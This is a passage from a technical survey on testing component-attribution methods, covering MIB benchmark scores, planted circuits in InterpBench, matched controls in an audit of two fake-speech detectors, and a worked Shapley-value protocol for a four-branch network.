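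*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on MIB in which the two measures favoured different entries. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR. The strongest CMD results came from an entry that, among other changes, discarded connections whose scores changed sign when its developers resampled the training data. On the task with names, that entry had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small, against 0.75 for a random ranking. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama, a task with only 110 training examples, it did worse than a plain gradient method, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later reported that a gradient method with modified backward passes had the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

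As of September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) leads MIB's private test with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns one number per component by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top components, replaces the rest with counterfactual activations, and adjusts the numbers so that the output still favours the right answer.

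A score of 5.6 is far above the roughly 1 that an exact imitation of the model would get. Such circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, probably because they leave out components that oppose it. That is useful for improving performance but less informative about how the intact model works. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for rewarding this and for drawing half of its average from circuits that contain more than half of the network. They add a measure called compactness, the share of cases in which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged so that small circuits count as much as large ones. On this measure their method either led or was close behind integrated gradients.

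The method also trains its scores with the same removal rule and nearly the same objective as the benchmark, so part of its lead comes from the circularity of removal curves. Its results across tasks are better evidence, since its scores for addition, subtraction and sums with months all ranked the same two attention heads highly. Adding a constant to all the learned scores changes nothing, so they define only an order and can't be used for additive prediction.

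Neither comparison includes Shapley values computed by removing combinations of components, so MIB does not test Shapley scores directly. The closest methods they include are integrated gradients and Expected Gradients, which measures the gradient at random points between two inputs and also underlies SHAP's gradient explainer. A Shapley entry should cover feed-forward blocks as well as heads, because the weak gradient methods disagreed with the leading one mainly about those blocks. A test restricted to heads would have made the weak methods look better.

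### Planted circuits

For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the correct answer against which to check a component score. InterpBench avoids this problem by using small transformers that its developers trained to carry out a known algorithm in known components. During training, they swap activations between inputs and penalise the network if the output differs from what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, or if it changes when they swap a component that should play no part.

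In the shared task's results, a method's success on MIB's language models poorly predicted its success at finding the planted circuits. Gradient scores with the mean as the removal rule had a CMD of 0.29 (lower is better) for GPT-2 small on the task with names, and scored 0.78 on InterpBench, where higher is better and a random ranking gets 0.44. A version with integrated gradients and counterfactual activations had a CMD of 0.03 but scored only 0.71 on InterpBench. The networks and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that one of the tests is wrong, but a method's success at preserving behaviour doesn't show that it finds the right parts.

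A planted circuit would also make a good test of a Shapley calculation. If two planted components can each do the same job, they should get equal scores, and every component outside the circuit should score 0. A method that gives credit to unused components clearly fails. Passing is weaker evidence, because the training that plants a circuit also makes the network unusually tidy.

Shah and colleagues planted a behaviour, rather than a circuit, by putting a blue square on half of the aeroplane pictures in a training set, so the classifier learned to call anything with a blue square an aeroplane. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. They used COAR scores from ten pairs of images to choose 25 filters, about 1% of the network, and removing them restored accuracy to 84% with little effect on ordinary images. This confirms that the scores were good enough for a repair,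 but not that they found all the filters involved, since no one knows which filters the classifier learned to use.

All of these tests concern location. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks don't test explanations of what the parts of a circuit do, and builds a benchmark for this on top of InterpBench.

### Matched controls

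Replacing a component's activation may change the output partly because of the disturbance itself, regardless of what information the replacement carries. A matched control measures this effect. One kind replaces the activation with random numbers that have the same mean and spread. Another changes other components of the same kind, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture* did with neurons from other domains.

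The 2026 audit of AASIST, which also compared probe directions, shows how much this can matter. It covered AASIST and SSL-AASIST, which replaces AASIST's fixed sound filters with a large pretrained speech encoder but keeps the design of the later layers. In each detector, the auditor ran a clip of one class (genuine or fake) and replaced the activations of the spectral or temporal branch with those from a clip of the other class.

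In SSL-AASIST's temporal branch, the effect on the verdict was 0.895. Random numbers with the same mean and spread had an effect of 0.645. Only 0.250 was left for the information about the class:

| Detector | Spectral branch, effect minus control | Temporal branch, effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| SSL-AASIST | 0.008 | 0.250 |

Subtracting the control reduced the ratio of the temporal branch's effect to the spectral branch's in SSL-AASIST from 128 to 31, but the temporal branch's effect was still larger. Subtraction is a rough correction. If the effect can't exceed 1, a control of 0.645 leaves at most 0.355 for anything else, so the true contribution of the class information may be larger than 0.250.

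The results also differed between the two detectors. AASIST relies on both branches about equally, while SSL-AASIST relies almost entirely on the temporal one. Both detectors end in a linear layer, so one can divide the final decision exactly among blocks of that layer's inputs. This exact calculation also differed between the detectors, with one block supplying 29% of the gap between genuine and fake speech in AASIST and 7% in SSL-AASIST. Of the nine findings that the auditor checked in both detectors, three held in both, one held under some conditions, three reversed, and two made no sense for the second detector.

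The audit is one person's project on two detectors, and several of the analyses of SSL-AASIST used a single training seed. SSL-AASIST was also trained with data augmentation and AASIST was not, so the encoder may not explain every difference. The audit can't be used to estimate how often such findings transfer, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that a finding about a branch must hold in another network with the same later layers.

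### A protocol for four branches

A network with four parallel branches, B0 to B3, is small enough for all of these tests. Suppose it detects fake speech, and the payoff is its accuracy on equal numbers of genuine and fake clips. Everything outside the branches stays intact.

1. Write down the players, payoff and removal rules in advance, and set aside some clips for testing.
2. Measure all 16 coalitions under two rules, for example each branch's mean output and its output on a randomly drawn clip. The intact network is the same under both, so this takes 31 measurements.
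3. Repeat this for five copies of the network, trained from different random seeds, for a total of 155 measurements.
4. On the clips set aside, swap in each branch's output from a clip of the opposite class, and compare the effect with that of random numbers of the same mean and spread.
5. Also on those clips, swap two branches at a time. Before looking at the results, use the scores to predict the order of the six pairs.

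The fifth step is needed because the first game already covers every coalition. No new sets of components remain to try, so the test has to use new kinds of intervention.

Suppose that in one copy accuracy is 90% with every branch and 50% with none. B0 and B1 can each do the same job, worth 10 points. B2 adds 24 points alone, and B2 and B3 add another 6 together. The exact results are:

| Branch | Shapley value | Loss from removing it alone |
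|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5 | 0 |
| B1 | 5 | 0 |
| B2 | 27 | 30 |
| B3 | 3 | 6 |

The four Shapley values reproduce the 16 payoffs with an R² of 0.95, which would pass most tests of additive prediction. However, the scores of B0 and B1 poorly predict the effect of removing either one.

What one may then write depends on which results come out:

| Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| B2 has the highest Shapley value under both rules | "In this trained copy, B2 contributes most to accuracy, averaged over combinations of branches." |
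| B2 has the highest value under only one rule | The same sentence, with the rule named in it |
| Removing B2 alone costs about 30 points under both rules | "This copy loses about 30 points of accuracy without B2." |
| Removing B0 or B1 costs nothing, and removing both costs 10 points | "Either B0 or B1 is enough for work worth 10 points." |
| Swapping B2's output between genuine and fake clips changes many more verdicts than matched random numbers do | "The verdict depends on information in B2 about whether the clip is genuine." |
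| The scores predict the order of the six pairs on new clips | "The scores also predict the relative effects of swapping pairs of branches." |
| One branch has more than half of the total in all five copies | "Networks trained in this way tend to concentrate on one branch." |

The last sentence needs the word "tend". Even if all five copies show the pattern, the 95% lower limit for its frequency is only about 55%, because a pattern that occurs in 55% of copies would appear in all five about 5% of the time. The leading branch may also have a different number in each copy. If the four branches start out alike, the chance that the same one leads in all five copies is 1 in 256, so a consistent lead for B2 would suggest that the design treats it differently.

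No row supports a mechanistic claim such as "B2 detects unnatural pauses". To support that claim, a researcher would have to run interchange interventions on the pauses and get the results they had predicted in advance.
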